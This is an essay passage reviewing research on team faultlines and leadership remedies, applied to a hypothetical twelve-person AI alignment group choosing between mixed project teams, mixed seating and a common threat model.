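Rico, Sanchez-Manzanares and colleagues (2012), in *Bridging Team Faultlines by Combining Task Role Assignment and Goal Structure Strategies*, tested the effects of roles and goals in 72 four-person teams with faultlines based on gender and educational major. They assigned roles that either followed the faultline or cut across it, and gave each team either a common goal or a separate goal for each subgroup. Teams with cross-cutting roles made better decisions when they had a common goal, because they exchanged and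 combined more of the relevant information. In teams whose roles followed the faultline, the type of goal made no difference.

A manager who announces a common goal but leaves each specialty to its own tasks may therefore achieve very little. But every team in the experiment had a faultline, so the results can't show how much of the damage the combination repaired. The teams also worked on a single decision-making task, which is much shorter than a research project.

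In 2006, Sawyer, Houlette and Yeagley compared groups in which members' differences coincided, groups in which those differences cut across one another, and groups whose members were all of the same race. Van Knippenberg and colleagues cite that study as evidence that a faultline can harm a group's performance even when only one person is on the minority side. Placing only one member of a specialty on each team may therefore not prevent every problem.

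MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bridging Faultlines in Diverse Teams* recommends that leaders concentrate on tasks while a team is new and turn to relationships once the team has settled how it communicates and coordinates. It warns that simple socialising can make differences more apparent and harden a faultline. This fits Lau and Murnighan's view that subgroups formed early tend to last. At the dinners and away days that managers often arrange for new teams, people can choose whom to talk to and will probably choose people like themselves.

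### Shared objectives

Some remedies keep the roles as they are and try to change what the division means to people. Van Knippenberg and colleagues studied whether shared objectives do this in the top management teams of 42 British manufacturing companies. They asked 392 managers how clear and worthwhile their team's objectives were and how far their colleagues agreed with those objectives, and 248 replied. The researchers then looked at each company's productivity and profitability over three years.

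In teams with less widely shared objectives, productivity was lower when gender coincided with length of service, and profitability was lower when gender coincided with professional background. Neither faultline had a detectable relationship with performance in teams with more widely shared objectives.

Agreement was fairly high everywhere, averaging 3.91 out of 5. The "low" teams in this comparison scored about 3.5, so the study compares moderate agreement with strong agreement. It provides little evidence about teams whose members want different things.

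The evidence is also weaker than the summary suggests. The researchers tested four faultlines against two measures of performance, and shared objectives made a significant difference in two of the eight tests. If shared objectives had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more significant results would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Each of those two analyses used 20 variables to explain the performance of 42 companies, which makes the estimates unstable. Only 4% of the managers were women, so a gender faultline usually meant one or two women in a team of men.

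Cause and effect are also hard to separate because teams with more widely shared objectives tended to be in companies that had previously been less productive (a correlation of −0.44). Perhaps managers in a struggling company share an obvious problem, which unites them more than any statement of objectives does. The researchers controlled for earlier performance, but that can't rule out this explanation.

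### Beliefs about difference

Homan, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2006), in *Bridging Faultlines by Valuing Diversity*, tried persuasion. They put 184 students into 46 groups, each with two men and two women. To create a strong faultline, they told the men that a test had shown they had an "M" personality and the women that they had an "F" personality, then seated the two pairs on opposite sides of a table. Each group listed items that would help people survive in a desert and explained why each was useful.

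In some groups, everyone had all the information about desert survival, while in others two members had one part and two had another. The researchers also persuaded some groups that diversity improves group performance and others that similarity does.

When members had different information, groups that believed in diversity performed better than groups that believed in similarity. Video recordings showed that they discussed and combined what they knew more thoroughly. When everyone had the same information, beliefs made no difference, presumably because nobody had anything new to contribute.

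Random assignment makes this good evidence that beliefs matter. But the experiment had no untreated control group, so praising diversity may have helped or praising similarity may have done harm. Few managers praise similarity, so a talk on the value of diversity might achieve less than the experiment implies.

A longer-lasting version of such a belief is a diversity climate, which is the staff's general sense of how much their workplace values differences among them. Chung, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *Cracking but Not Breaking*, studied it among 1,652 managers in 76 work units. Managers behaved less loyally towards their employer in units with stronger gender faultlines, but a supportive climate reduced this effect. A supportive climate also increased the benefits of faultlines based on job function, and those benefits disappeared where the climate was poor.

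This suggests that a good climate doesn't work simply by making people forget their differences, because then the benefits of the functional faultlines should have shrunk along with the harm from the gender ones. However, loyalty is different from performance, and someone can be loyal to a company while ignoring other teams in it. Staff who already felt loyal might also have described their unit's climate more favourably.

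Top management teams show a similar contrast. Wu, Markoczy and colleagues (2021), in *Top Management Team Demographic-Faultline Strength and Strategic Change*, found that task-related faultlines helped subgroups share knowledge and made it easier for the team to change strategy, especially when the company's environment was changing quickly. Relationship-related faultlines generally made such change harder. AI research also changes quickly, so a group that broke up all its specialties could lose knowledge sharing that helps it change direction.

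### Leading different kinds of subgroup

Carton and Cummings argue that a leader should act differently depending on what holds the subgroups together. Their proposals are:

| Basis of the subgroups | Before work begins | As the team forms | Once it is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Assign roles that don't follow the subgroups | Encourage people to feel they belong to both their subgroup and the team | Keep members of different subgroups in contact |
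| Resources | Obtain what each subgroup needs | Divide resources by a process that people consider fair | Let subgroups renegotiate, and look for deals that help both |
| Knowledge | Train people together so that they share a vocabulary and a view of the problem | Give each subgroup the part of the task it knows best | Carry information between subgroups |

When subgroups are based on identity, the advice is for the leader to mix them when assigning roles. When they are based on knowledge, the leader should divide the work along subgroup lines, so that everyone knows whom to ask about what. A leader who misjudges which kind it is could make things worse, either by giving theorists testing work they do badly or by letting two hostile sides retreat into separate projects.

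Many teams have both problems. Where discipline coincides with gender, dividing the work by expertise also divides it by gender. As a compromise, specialists could lead the part they know best and work on it with someone from another specialty. No one has directly tested this compromise or the proposals in the table, although the experiment by Rico and colleagues gives some support to mixing roles.

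### Whether unity silences disagreement

A team that feels more united might argue less and miss some arguments that would have improved its work. An evaluator who doubts a colleague's interpretability result could keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal. In Phillips and colleagues' experiment with newcomers, the groups that performed better thought they had worked together less well. Bezrukova and colleagues found that team identification correlated with better performance, but that finding doesn't show whether people who identified with their team spoke up less.

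Team members can share aims without sharing opinions. In their questionnaire, van Knippenberg and colleagues asked about the team's objectives, not about how to reach them. A mathematician and a tester can both want to know by March whether a model is safe to release, and still disagree about whether a proof or a test would settle it. Their shared aim may even give them a reason to argue about it.

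Both experiments offer some support for this. A common goal increased the exchange of information in teams with cross-cutting roles, and so did a belief in the value of diversity in groups whose members knew different things. But the participants mainly had to share facts, which is easier than telling a colleague that their last six months of work rest on a mistake. Neither study shows that people in a united team are still willing to do that.

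The group's objective also matters. Someone who finds a serious failure has done their job if the objective is to find out whether a model is safe, but has set the group back if the objective is to show that it is safe. The second objective could suppress disagreement even in a group that values it.

### Three changes in a group of twelve

Suppose an alignment group has four people each in interpretability, evaluations and theory. Each set of four works at its own site and joined at a different time from the other two. The average silhouette width is 1.00, because people who do the same kind of work also share a site and a joining date, while people who do different kinds share neither. Of the 66 possible pairs of colleagues, 48 cross a dividing line, and none of those pairs works at the same site.

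The group is considering three changes:

| Change | Step it acts on | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed project teams | Composition of each project team, and activation | Remote work, and less time with fellow specialists | Experiments on other kinds of team |
| Mixed seating | Composition of each site, and activation | Six people have to move | Indirect |
| A common written threat model | How members respond to the division | A few days of writing, and possibly hidden disagreement | An inference from studies of shared aims |

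The group could form four mixed project teams of three, with one person from each kind of work, so that no team could split by specialty, site or cohort. Each round of projects would bring together 12 of the 48 possible pairs of people who do different kinds of work. With the right rotation, all 48 pairs would have worked together after four rounds, or two years if each project lasted six months. Joint projects between laboratories usually mix people less thoroughly. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, tested each other's models with separate teams.

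Each team would need a joint product, such as one judgement on whether a model is hiding its abilities, so that its members have to combine what they know. If a team could instead deliver three separately written chapters, the experiment by Rico and colleagues suggests that the mixing would do less good. Each specialist would also lack a teammate who can check a proof or a probe. Two teams of six, with two people from each kind of work on each team, would solve that problem but allow subgroups to form within them. Carton and Cummings found in their field study that teams with three or more knowledge-based subgroups did well, so this is a reasonable alternative.

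Mixed seating is harder to arrange because the group has three sites. Each site could keep two of its four people and send one to each of the other sites, which would require six people to move. Fifteen of the 48 cross-line pairs would then share an office, but only 3 of the 18 pairs who do the same kind of work would share one, down from all 18. The kind of work would also still coincide with hiring cohort.

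There is little evidence for moving them. Homan and colleagues used separate seating to strengthen a faultline, but they combined it with gender and the fake personality results, so the effect of seating alone is unknown. Polzer and colleagues' study of dispersed teams suggests that location matters, but it compared different teams and didn't move anyone. It would be cheaper for all twelve to spend a few weeks a year at one site, working in their mixed project teams.

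A common threat model is a shared opinion about how AI would come to cause harm, rather than a shared objective. People with shared aims can work together without agreeing on one. If all twelve people were asked to sign the same threat model, some would probably sign without believing it. The group could also lose the benefit of having people work on different dangers when nobody knows which is the most serious.

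A divided group could write down the decision it has to make, the threat models its members hold, and the evidence that would make each threat model more or less likely. A colleague who fears hidden goals would then have to say what evidence, other than more clean trials, would reassure them. Writing this document would be a good first task for mixed project teams. It takes days instead of months, and it would show the group early whether its members disagree about the danger or only about how to look for it.
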